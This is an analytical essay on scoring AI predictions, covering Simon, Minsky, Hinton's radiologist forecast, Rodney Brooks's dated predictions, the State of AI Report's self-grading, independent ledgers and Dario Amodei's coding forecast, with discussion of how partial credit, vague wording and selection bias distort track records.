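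Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance of Simon's who had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The acquaintance's memory may be unreliable, since he misdates the speech by a year and people tend to remember the times they were right. But knowing chess was plausibly more useful for judging this forecast than knowing AI.

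Simon and Newell's chess forecast failed as a dated prediction, though they were right that a machine could beat the best human player. They were closer to the truth than anyone who said it would never happen, and their forecast was useful to people who only wanted to know whether it was possible. But they said it would happen within ten years, and somebody who had planned around that date would have waited four times as long.

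Their reasoning was also less accurate than the eventual result suggests. They expected computers to succeed with heuristics, the rules of thumb that human experts use, but Deep Blue relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions with hardware that nobody had in 1957. Some early researchers also thought that understanding great chess would mean reaching "the core of human intellectual behavior" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*), but when Deep Blue won, it could do very little except play chess.

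### Simon's twenty years

Simon's broader forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." It is usually dated to 1965. "Boys Who Cried AI" credits it to his book of that year, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and sets the deadline at 1985. But Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, found the sentence in a piece from 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Machines could not do all the work a person can by either date.

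Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. Simon's sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work it is relatively best at, even if one of them could do all of it. Simon expected people to keep the jobs that involve dealing flexibly with rough physical surroundings or serving people face to face.

This context softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage still applies when machines can do everything, and Simon began his sentence with "technologically", which separated what machines could do from what people would pay to have them do. His claim about capability failed, but his claim about jobs held up rather well, since in 1980 people still did nearly all of the work he had expected them to keep.

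### The quotation Minsky denied

Darrach (1970), in the November *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky said it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and would be a genius a few months later. Other researchers thought this a bit hopeful and told Darrach, "give us 15 years". The first deadline passed in 1978 and the second in 1985.

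Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that report his written denial, and a 1997 interview in which he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot in Darrach's article, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described the robot rolling down a corridor and searching room after room, but Raphael said his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

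Nobody seems to have a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, and he had an obvious motive to disown the remark once it looked foolish. Still, Darrach is a poor witness, so the quotation shouldn't count as an established miss for Minsky.

Minsky did make other forecasts under his own name. In a 1967 book he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997. In 1961 he had said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", which can't be scored because of the word "may". He later said that around 1970 he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years, a range too long for anyone alive at the time to see it proved wrong.

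In the same years Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser guesses that Shannon's reputation was then higher than Simon's or Minsky's, so a listener who deferred to the most eminent scientist might have done quite well, though he would have needed to know which one to pick. At a 1961 panel John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked "how long do we have to wait?" after Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do.

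### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is the best known of the modern misses. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added, as quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." According to Data Skeptic, he was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, links to a video.

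Hinton was making a claim about capability, giving advice based on it, and hedging the date. People who quote him tend to treat these as a single prediction. *Boys Who Cried AI* gives the deadline as 2021, leaves out the hedge, and marks the forecast wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown. But Hinton's words about five years concerned how well AI would read scans, which employment doesn't measure. A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* instead put the deadline at November 2026, but said radiologists should be "completely replaceable" by then, which is a stronger claim than Hinton made.

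Hinton also misremembers his prediction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalls saying that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years, which is harsher than what he said. He also recalls making the prediction in a hospital lecture, which he hadn't thought of as a public statement. He may have said it there too, but the video shows him on a conference stage.

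By 2021, AI did not read scans better than radiologists, except on some narrow tasks. Even in 2025, according to an analysis that Gans quotes, most radiology models detected a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. If "completely obvious" means a probability of 95%, Hinton's five-year forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.90 out of a possible 1.

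The ten-year version of the prediction is closer to being right. In September 2026 a Chinese team published RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen on CT scans (detailed X-ray images taken in slices). According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), the researchers compared its readings of 300 patients' scans with those of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, including eight of the eleven senior radiologists, and the other three seniors did slightly better than the model. The test left out the medical history and laboratory results that a doctor would normally have, which probably put the radiologists at a disadvantage. With RADAR's help, the same radiologists detected about 10% more of the disease present, as *RADAR*'s summary also reports.

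AI has done well on narrower tasks too. HealthDay (2026) reports that a Mayo Clinic model outdid radiologists at finding pancreatic cancer on scans taken before anyone could see a tumour. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. Radiologists took part in that screening, so the trial shows that AI improves the reading of scans, not that AI alone beats a radiologist.

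However, OpenAI's GPT-5 did much worse than qualified radiologists when *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 hard cases. The radiologists got 79% of the CT cases and 98% of the MRI cases right, while GPT-5 got 22% and 45%. Those models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed a great deal. But as of late November 2026, a product that drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays was still "investigational", according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

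By the end of the ten years, AI had read abdominal CT scans better than most of the radiologists in one good test, but nobody had shown the same for radiology as a whole. Hinton never said which scans or which radiologists he meant, so his forecast came true with about two months to spare on a generous reading and failed on a strict one. He also gave ten years only as a possibility, so he deserves less credit than he would for a forecast of "80% by 2026".

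Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists can't be scored as true or false, but following it would have turned out badly. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut the supply of new ones from about 2021. The economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, estimates that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade and says there is still a "huge shortage". In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements, of which 1,470 had been up for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to Gans. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) says the number of radiologists has not kept up with the use of CT.

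Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton doesn't bear on what he said. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets the forecast beside a shortfall of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners and don't interpret the images.

Gans points out that Hinton's expertise covered the capability claim but not the advice, and Hinton now more or less agrees. He told Big Technology that he hadn't allowed for demand, since doctors order more scans when readings are cheaper. He had also based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked people and took a job that involved only interpreting scans. But by the figure Gans cites, diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes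 the final one, so in 2021 radiologists would still have had to sign the reports of even a perfect machine reader.

Another reason to keep training radiologists is that, as Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

### "Off only on timing"

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction, and that he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had often encountered this defence. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he asked some of them beforehand how much a wrong forecast should lower their confidence in their view of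 the world. When their forecasts turned out wrong, their confidence fell much less than they had said it should.

The experts whose forecasts failed gave various reasons. Some said that the conditions they had assumed never held, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had very nearly happened, that politics is too unpredictable for this kind of scoring, or that an unlikely outcome had occurred. Some said they had made the right mistake, since it is safer to overrate a threat than to underrate it, and some said they were wrong only about the timing. Any of these can be true in a given case, but the experts showed their bias by seldom wondering, when they had been right, whether they had merely been lucky.

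The timing defence is fair if the forecaster acknowledged, before the deadline passed, that the event might come late. Simon left no room for delay, because he said a computer "will" beat the champion within ten years. Suppose he had instead given it an even chance in the first decade, and the same chance in each later decade if it hadn't happened yet. The chance of waiting forty years would then be one in sixteen, or about 6%. The miss would still count against him, but he could reasonably blame bad luck.

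It is also fairer when the forecaster names a new date. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton admitted he was off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years from 2016 gives 2031, so he has in effect made a second forecast that people can check. But in June 2026 he told Big Technology only that AI would read nearly all scans "in the end", which can never be refuted because it has no date. A forecaster who still predicts the event but drops the date has withdrawn the forecast, and shouldn't get credit for it if the event happens later.

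I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, changed his dates more openly. According to Muehlhauser, he guessed in 1962 that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978, sixteen years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was then twenty-four years away.

### Always about twenty years ahead

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 257 published predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was written. Experts chose that range about as often as non-experts, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that the experts' dates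 were any better. The data also didn't support a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

A twenty-year forecast is convenient because it is soon enough to interest an audience or a funder, but the forecaster will probably have moved on before anyone checks it. The clustering of forecasts around twenty years doesn't prove that people were being evasive, or that every such forecast is wrong. If human-level AI does arrive, anyone who predicted it twenty years earlier with a twenty-year forecast will have been right, by luck or otherwise.

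The 95 forecasts are also weaker evidence than a reader might expect from so many. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. The futurists probably influenced one another. People who find AI exciting are also probably more likely to publish a date for it. When researchers surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

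## Forecasters who grade themselves: Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report

Other people have mostly had to grade the predictions of Simon, Minsky and Hinton, sometimes decades later and with the date or the quotation itself in dispute. Some forecasters now publish a list of predictions and grade it themselves on a fixed date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the annual *State of AI Report* both began doing this in 2018.

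### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks, who had worked in AI since 1976, published *My Dated Predictions*. He complained that pundits, himself included, could make wild claims about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong". So he listed predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

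Each prediction has a date in one of three forms. "No earlier than" 2028 means the event won't happen before 2028, and "by" 2028 means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of a technology already existed. He thought electric cars were fairly easy because manufacturers had a century's practice at making everything but the new drive train, whereas for passenger trains in vacuum tubes (the "hyperloop") almost everything still had to be invented. He also expected people to adopt new things slowly, and gave the example of a new addressing standard for the internet. Engineers finished it in 1996, and his method would have led him to predict universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic.

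Brooks also expected people to dispute his grading by insisting that things he had put far in the future had already happened. He had recently drawn similar objections by tweeting that astronauts reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. People replied that the spacecraft's tracking used a statistical technique that they said was machine learning.

### Four predictions, from wording to verdict

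Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he counts this as correct because the next big thing was large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the key paper on them had come out in June 2017. He says he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs.

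But LLMs are a form of deep learning, so they can't literally be what comes beyond it. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks paraphrases the prediction as "something new and big" and leaves out the condition that it be beyond deep learning. His looser reading does have some support from 2018. When a reader objected that deep learning wasn't going away, Brooks agreed and said he only meant that AI would get "a new poster child" and a new bubble of hype. LLMs fit that description well. He also suggested measuring whether applicants to the top graduate schools mentioned the new thing more often than deep learning, which someone with access to the applications could still do. On the strict reading, the prediction remains open until the end of 2027.

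Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would start picking people up and dropping them off anywhere within at least part of one big American city no earlier than 2032. By 2025 Google's Waymo was running taxis without drivers in five major cities, and Brooks writes that such services "feel like Uber or Lyft". So they seem to have arrived at least six years before his earliest date.

Brooks resists this verdict. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened but people behind the scenes are doing part of the work. Waymo is one of his examples. Its remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and it pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do at dark signals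 that the cars blocked junctions.

This shows that Waymo's cars still need people, but the 2018 predictions didn't say how much remote help a driverless car could have. Brooks also applies the standard unevenly. He had predicted driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counts cars with remote operators towards the 50, because the world has "changed out from under me". Even with this concession, he expects the prediction to hold, since he thinks Waymo will reach only about ten cities in 2026 and sees no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. The same concession would require him to mark the 2032 prediction wrong.

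Brooks has a better defence in his original post, where he wrote that his milestones concern sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. If Waymo's taxis still lose money, he can argue that they don't meet the terms he set in advance.

The last example is a robot that can help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks predicted that it would arrive no earlier than 2028. In the summer of 2026 he marked the prediction correct, eighteen months early, because nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of the tasks reliably. He is probably right that nobody will sell one before 2028. In the same passage, though, he says he was "way too optimistic" in 2018 about how much research governments would fund.

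In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well overall but were a little too optimistic. He also described one he nearly got wrong. Bitcoin was trading at around $13,000 when he wrote the original post, and he almost included a date for its fall to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was sensible, and it shows that a published record depends on what the forecaster leaves out.

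Brooks missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. He calls the growth very surprising, but he had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so his biggest surprise doesn't appear in his tables as an error.

### How "no earlier than" rewards pessimism

Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard* counts a prediction of "no earlier than 2019" as accurate if the event did not happen before 2019, even if it happens in 2090 or never. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than the forecaster expected. Someone who attaches such dates to difficult, overhyped projects will build up a good record without knowing when any of them will succeed.

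Of the eighteen predictions about cars in the 2018 post, only one has a "by" date. The rest can't be marked wrong for being too optimistic. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Brooks calls the date "probably wildly optimistic" and the prediction solid, and under his rules both are true. He says much the same about his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, which he now expects to tick off as "not wrong". If the first colony is founded in 2090, his date of 2036 will be 54 years too early but will get the same grade as a forecast of 2090.

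These predictions were still somewhat informative in 2018, because other people were naming earlier dates. SpaceX was talking about landing cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks said no earlier than 2026. Some readers took offence at his pessimism about electric cars. A "no earlier than" date is a fair test of whether an optimist or a pessimist is right, but it doesn't measure how well the pessimist can predict when an event will happen.

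Brooks could have fixed this by also giving the date by which he thought each event had a 50% chance of happening. Suppose he had given ten unrelated projects a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and none did. If his probabilities were right, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so the record would clearly show he had been too optimistic.

A few of his dates have simpler faults. In a post published on January 1, 2018, he predicted "academic rumblings" about the limits of deep learning by 2017, and noted that this was already happening. He gave the deployment date for a chatbot that could hold a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns as just "2025", so it is unclear whether he meant by 2025 or no earlier than 2025.

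### From dated to "directional" predictions

In January 2026 Brooks announced that he would drop the long tables from his yearly post, and he did so that summer. One reason was that fewer predictions were coming due. After he graded the last of those due before 2030 that summer, nineteen remained. He also said that many technologies had developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. For example, by "flying cars" he had meant cars that could also fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters with no wheels. He will still mention each old prediction when its date arrives.

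Alongside them he will track five "directional" predictions for the decade up to 1 January 2036, from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*:

- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and "no one else matters".
- Robot hands will "remain pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
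- Academics will produce several promising alternatives to today's neural networks, but no clear winner.
- LLMs that can explain which data led to an answer will be key to tolerable products, and companies will surround LLMs with mechanisms to keep them boxed in.

Brooks's prediction that robot hands will remain pathetic is harder to grade than one about whether electric cars reached 30% of sales, which anyone can look up. Brooks himself decides whether a hand is pathetic, and his own company sells wheeled robots for warehouses. The deadline is also unclear, because he says that none of the five predictions covers what happens after the ten years, yet he predicts that hands will remain pathetic "beyond 2036". His prediction about Waymo and Zoox is easier to test, because it would fail if a third company were running the country's largest driverless taxi service in 2035.

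The one about hands could have read:

> On 1 January 2036, no robot hand on general sale will be able to do fifteen of these twenty household jobs in less than twice the time a person takes.

With the twenty jobs listed, this prediction could turn out to be false. Brooks might answer that precise terms become outdated, as his definition of a flying car did, and that a general statement about robot hands will still mean something in ten years. That is a real drawback of precision, but he could have published both the general statement and the testable one, then explained in 2036 why their results differed, if they did.

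### How the State of AI Report grades itself

Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, writes the *State of AI Report*, a long slide deck released each autumn. Ian Hogarth was his co-author until 2022, according to Benaich's *State of AI Report* reference page. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which the next edition grades. The record has grown quickly because the forecasts cover one year, compared with Brooks's thirty-two. Up to the October 2026 edition, Benaich and his colleagues had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

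According to the State of AI Report's page about its accuracy, every forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. Each grade comes with a one-line reason, and the authors promise never to edit the original wording or quietly revise a verdict. A grade of partial means the forecast was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. The authors admit that grading takes judgement and tell readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

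Many of the forecasts have several conditions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, reports that in the 2026 edition such a forecast counts as a hit only if it meets all of them. One 2025 forecast was that AI agents would start to do people's shopping in earnest. Its two thresholds were more than 5% of large retailers' online sales and $5 billion of advertising aimed at agents. Agents did buy things, but neither threshold was reached, so Benaich recorded a miss. Lee considers this the most useful of the 2025 forecasts because the thresholds show that agent shopping had begun but was still small.

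A partial grade is harder to interpret. In October 2025 Benaich forecast that "Datacenter NIMBYism takes the US by storm and sways certain 2026 midterm/gubernatorial elections." (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) The first half came true. Benaich reports in *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026, and that 71% of Americans in a Gallup survey opposed having an AI data centre in their area. Benaich graded the forecast a partial because the new edition came out on 8 October, before the elections on 3 November, when nobody yet knew the effect on the results.

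He could have left it open for another month. The partial grade also hides how hard the second half would be to judge even after the vote, since the forecast doesn't say what it means to sway an election. It could mean that a candidate loses because of a data centre, or only that some voters mention data centres to pollsters. The forecast now appears at the top of State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, although the entry explains that the grade was partial.

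Half credit can raise a score considerably when a forecast has more than one condition. Suppose a forecast has two independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met. Both will be met 49% of the time, and exactly one 42% of the time. If meeting only one earns half credit, the forecaster can expect to average 70% on such forecasts, even though fewer than half come true.

The published accuracy therefore depends on how one counts partials. Over all 69 forecasts, it is 48% if partials count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half a hit. For the 59 forecasts graded before October 2026, the report's accuracy page gave 53% and 59%, while its State of AI Report scorecard gave 66% "with partial credit", which is correct only if every partial counts as a full hit. Partials also became more common. Benaich graded eight of those 59 forecasts as partials, then five of the ten from 2025. Only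 two of those ten were hits.

The evidence is mixed on whether Benaich marks his own forecasts leniently. *The Calls We Got Right* counts as correct a forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations" within a year, because Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research but is hardly dedicated to it, since its main business is building and selling AI models. But *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the previous year's marking harsh and said Benaich could have claimed seven hits out of ten instead of five.

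### Why a 48% hit rate means little

Benaich got 33 of his 69 forecasts right. How good that record is depends on how likely the forecasts were to come true. If each had a 20% chance, he should have expected about 14 to be right, and 33 would be extraordinary. If each had an 80% chance, he should have expected about 55, and 33 would be poor.

The *State of AI Report* says that most of its forecasts are of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. The defence is reasonable, but the report hasn't measured how unusual the events were. An outsider's impression doesn't settle the question either. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that most of the 2025 forecasts looked unsurprising, but eight out of ten failed to come true in full.

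Benaich also doesn't say how confident he was, so his 33 hits are consistent with overconfidence, good calibration or too much caution. If he meant "90% likely" each time, and a partial counts as a failure, his Brier score would be 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% about everything. If he meant "about even", he was well calibrated, but his forecasts were no better than coin tosses at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. If he meant "30% likely, but more than you think", he was too cautious.

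Putting a probability beside each forecast would fix part of this. To measure how difficult the forecasts were, Benaich would also need someone else's probabilities for the same events. The scorecard already invites readers to vote on the open forecasts. If readers gave the events an average probability of 20% and half the events happened, Benaich would have shown that he knew something they didn't. It would be better to collect the votes before readers see his view, since many presumably read the report because they trust him.

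In July 2026, with half credit for partly correct forecasts, the forecasts about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics 38%. The difference doesn't mean much, because only four forecasts were about geopolitics. One more hit would have raised their score to 63%.

Benaich's misses, like Hinton's, were often errors of timing. In 2018 he and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it a miss in 2019 and did not change that grade later, even though chips were central to American export controls by 2022. According to the accuracy page, a prediction counts as a forecast only if it can be wrong about timing.

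### "AGI 2027"

The last of the nine new forecasts in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. Lee found only a remark on an explanatory page predicting AGI in 2027 because AI is progressing so fast. Benaich's launch essay discusses three of the nine forecasts, but not this one. Benaich does cite evidence of speed in the essay, such as Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of its measured research and development on models in August, up from under 1% in February. But he doesn't say how much faster or better AI has to get before it counts as AGI.

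Lee sorts the nine forecasts by how easily someone could grade them from public documents. One forecast is that Visa or Mastercard will write rules on who is liable for an AI agent's disputed payments, which is easy to grade because card companies publish their rules. It is hard to grade the forecast that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research, because someone has to decide what counts as beating it. Lee marks "AGI 2027" as impossible to grade.

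People usually mean by AGI an AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive work. Whether one says "most" or "all" makes a large difference. A definition based on "most" might be:

> By 31 December 2027, a single AI model on public sale will score at least as well as the typical qualified professional on computer-based tests for 25 of 30 listed office occupations.

And one based on "all" might be:

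> By 31 December 2027, a single AI system can take any of 100 randomly chosen office jobs, learn it within a month from the instructions a new employee would get, and then do it for three months with no more supervision than that employee would need.

Both are defensible. A test score is easy to compare with a human's, and a machine that passes professional exams in 25 occupations can reasonably be called general. But employers don't pay people to pass exams, and a machine that can't learn a new job lacks an ability that nearly every human worker has.

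Suppose that by the end of 2027 a model passes the tests for 27 of the 30 occupations but, when put to work as a payroll clerk, keeps repeating mistakes that its supervisor corrected in the first week. The forecast would then be right under the first definition and wrong under the second. This outcome is quite plausible. Benaich writes that models are reaching the ceilings of difficult tests within months, but another of his nine forecasts is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model. He would have no reason to forecast this if he thought learning on the job was already a solved problem.

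The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, has made the opposite forecast, that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also grades himself, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Unless the two men agree on a definition of AGI, each could count his own forecast as correct for the same year.

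Even the deadline is uncertain. Benaich's forecasts cover twelve months, and if the next edition comes out in October 2027 as usual, he will have to grade this one with almost three months of 2027 left.

Lee offers two points in Benaich's defence. The forecast may be meant more to mark the report's tenth year than to be a serious measurement. And because nobody agrees on what AGI is, choosing a definition practically determines the date, so it may be more honest to leave AGI undefined. But the second point is a reason to publish more than one definition, with a probability for each. Other forecasters have chosen a definition. The LEAP expert panel's, for example, requires AI to outdo top professionals at 90% of non-physical work.

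### Outside graders and the ledgers

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, and they have a reason to keep the record going for years. They can also be hard on themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress on the measurable predictions in their AI 2027 scenario was running at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. But self-graders also choose the questions, interpret the wording and announce the results. Brooks's treatment of Waymo shows how an honest forecaster can end up applying a different standard to each question, a problem that an independent grader ought to handle better.

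The independent graders so far are mostly small websites. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, with a written rule for each verdict and archived copies of the evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven entries, one as a hit and four as misses. Two AI models from different companies independently check the verdicts.

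One of the misses is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Like "Boys Who Cried AI", the ledger grades it on the number of working radiologists, not on how well AI reads scans. Both AI models agreed with the verdict, which suggests that the evidence supports a miss under the ledger's rule, but does not suggest that the rule is a suitable test of what Hinton forecast.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* makes a similar mistake with Brooks. It lists him as wrong for predicting that the deep-learning era would end by 2020. He had predicted that the popular press would start running stories saying the era was over, which is a much easier prediction to get right.

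The choice of entries does even more damage. *Methodology & scope* sets out the rules for "Boys Who Cried AI", an archive that The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits to Patrick Grady. Once a prediction's date has passed, the archive includes it only if events have proved it wrong or the forecaster has retracted it. Because this excludes correct predictions, the archive is useful for studying how eminent people go wrong, but not for working out how often they do.

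Keenable's list contains 44 missed predictions, of which only two were too pessimistic. This is weaker evidence that people overestimate AI than it seems, because the list collects missed deadlines, and people who expect AI to progress slowly seldom set deadlines. If someone says that a thing is decades away and it happens the next year, no deadline has passed, so the mistake is unlikely to be counted.

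*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares what several groups had expected with eighteen months of actual progress, and reaches the opposite result. AI researchers, the general public and Todd himself had expected too little progress, and only the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Todd writes about AI timelines for a living and picked the forecasts himself, so his selection needs checking as well. Still, his method can detect forecasts that were too cautious as well as those that were too optimistic, while a list of missed deadlines can only show the optimistic ones.

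Another ledger, *AI Prediction Scorecard*, sensibly leaves out vague claims, but it also leaves out hedged probabilities, which it should include. Anyone can score a forecast like "30% by 2027" as part of a longer record. Without such forecasts, the ledger will mostly contain predictions from people who claimed to be certain, and AI forecasters will look more reckless than they are.

The simplest remedy is to choose the entries before anyone knows how they turn out. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata gathered predictions made during 2025 by optimists and sceptics for readers to evaluate later. The wording of a prediction can still be a problem, but the forecaster can help by saying what he meant while the outcome is unknown, then letting somebody else judge it. Benaich could still do this for "AGI 2027" by publishing a dated note with a definition, a probability and the name of an outside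 judge, which his rule against editing old forecasts allows. The note would be much more useful in December 2026 than in October 2027.

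## Dario Amodei's forecasts on code, jobs and powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, helps build the systems he makes forecasts about, while Brooks and Benaich mostly forecast what other people will build. He also sees unreleased models and internal figures that outsiders don't. In the spring of 2025, he and Anthropic forecast how much code AI would write, what it would do to junior office jobs, and when it would surpass Nobel Prize winners.

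### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The six months ended on 10 September 2025 and the twelve on 10 March 2026.

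"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was generalising from his own company. But Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean "all the code produced". Amodei also didn't say how to count code. A line that a programmer runs once and throws away might count as much as a line in a finished product, or not at all.

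Amodei expected that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive until it could do those things too. So the fact that software companies still employ programmers doesn't count against this forecast.

The next day IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed and said the share would be "more like 20-30%". Krishna gave no date, and Google had already said that AI wrote more than 25% of its new code, so his forecast could come true with little or no further progress.

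A few days before the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade Amodei's forecast, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact share, but these estimates would have to be far too low for the forecast of 90% to be correct.

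Amodei judged his prediction more favorably. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported his first answer.

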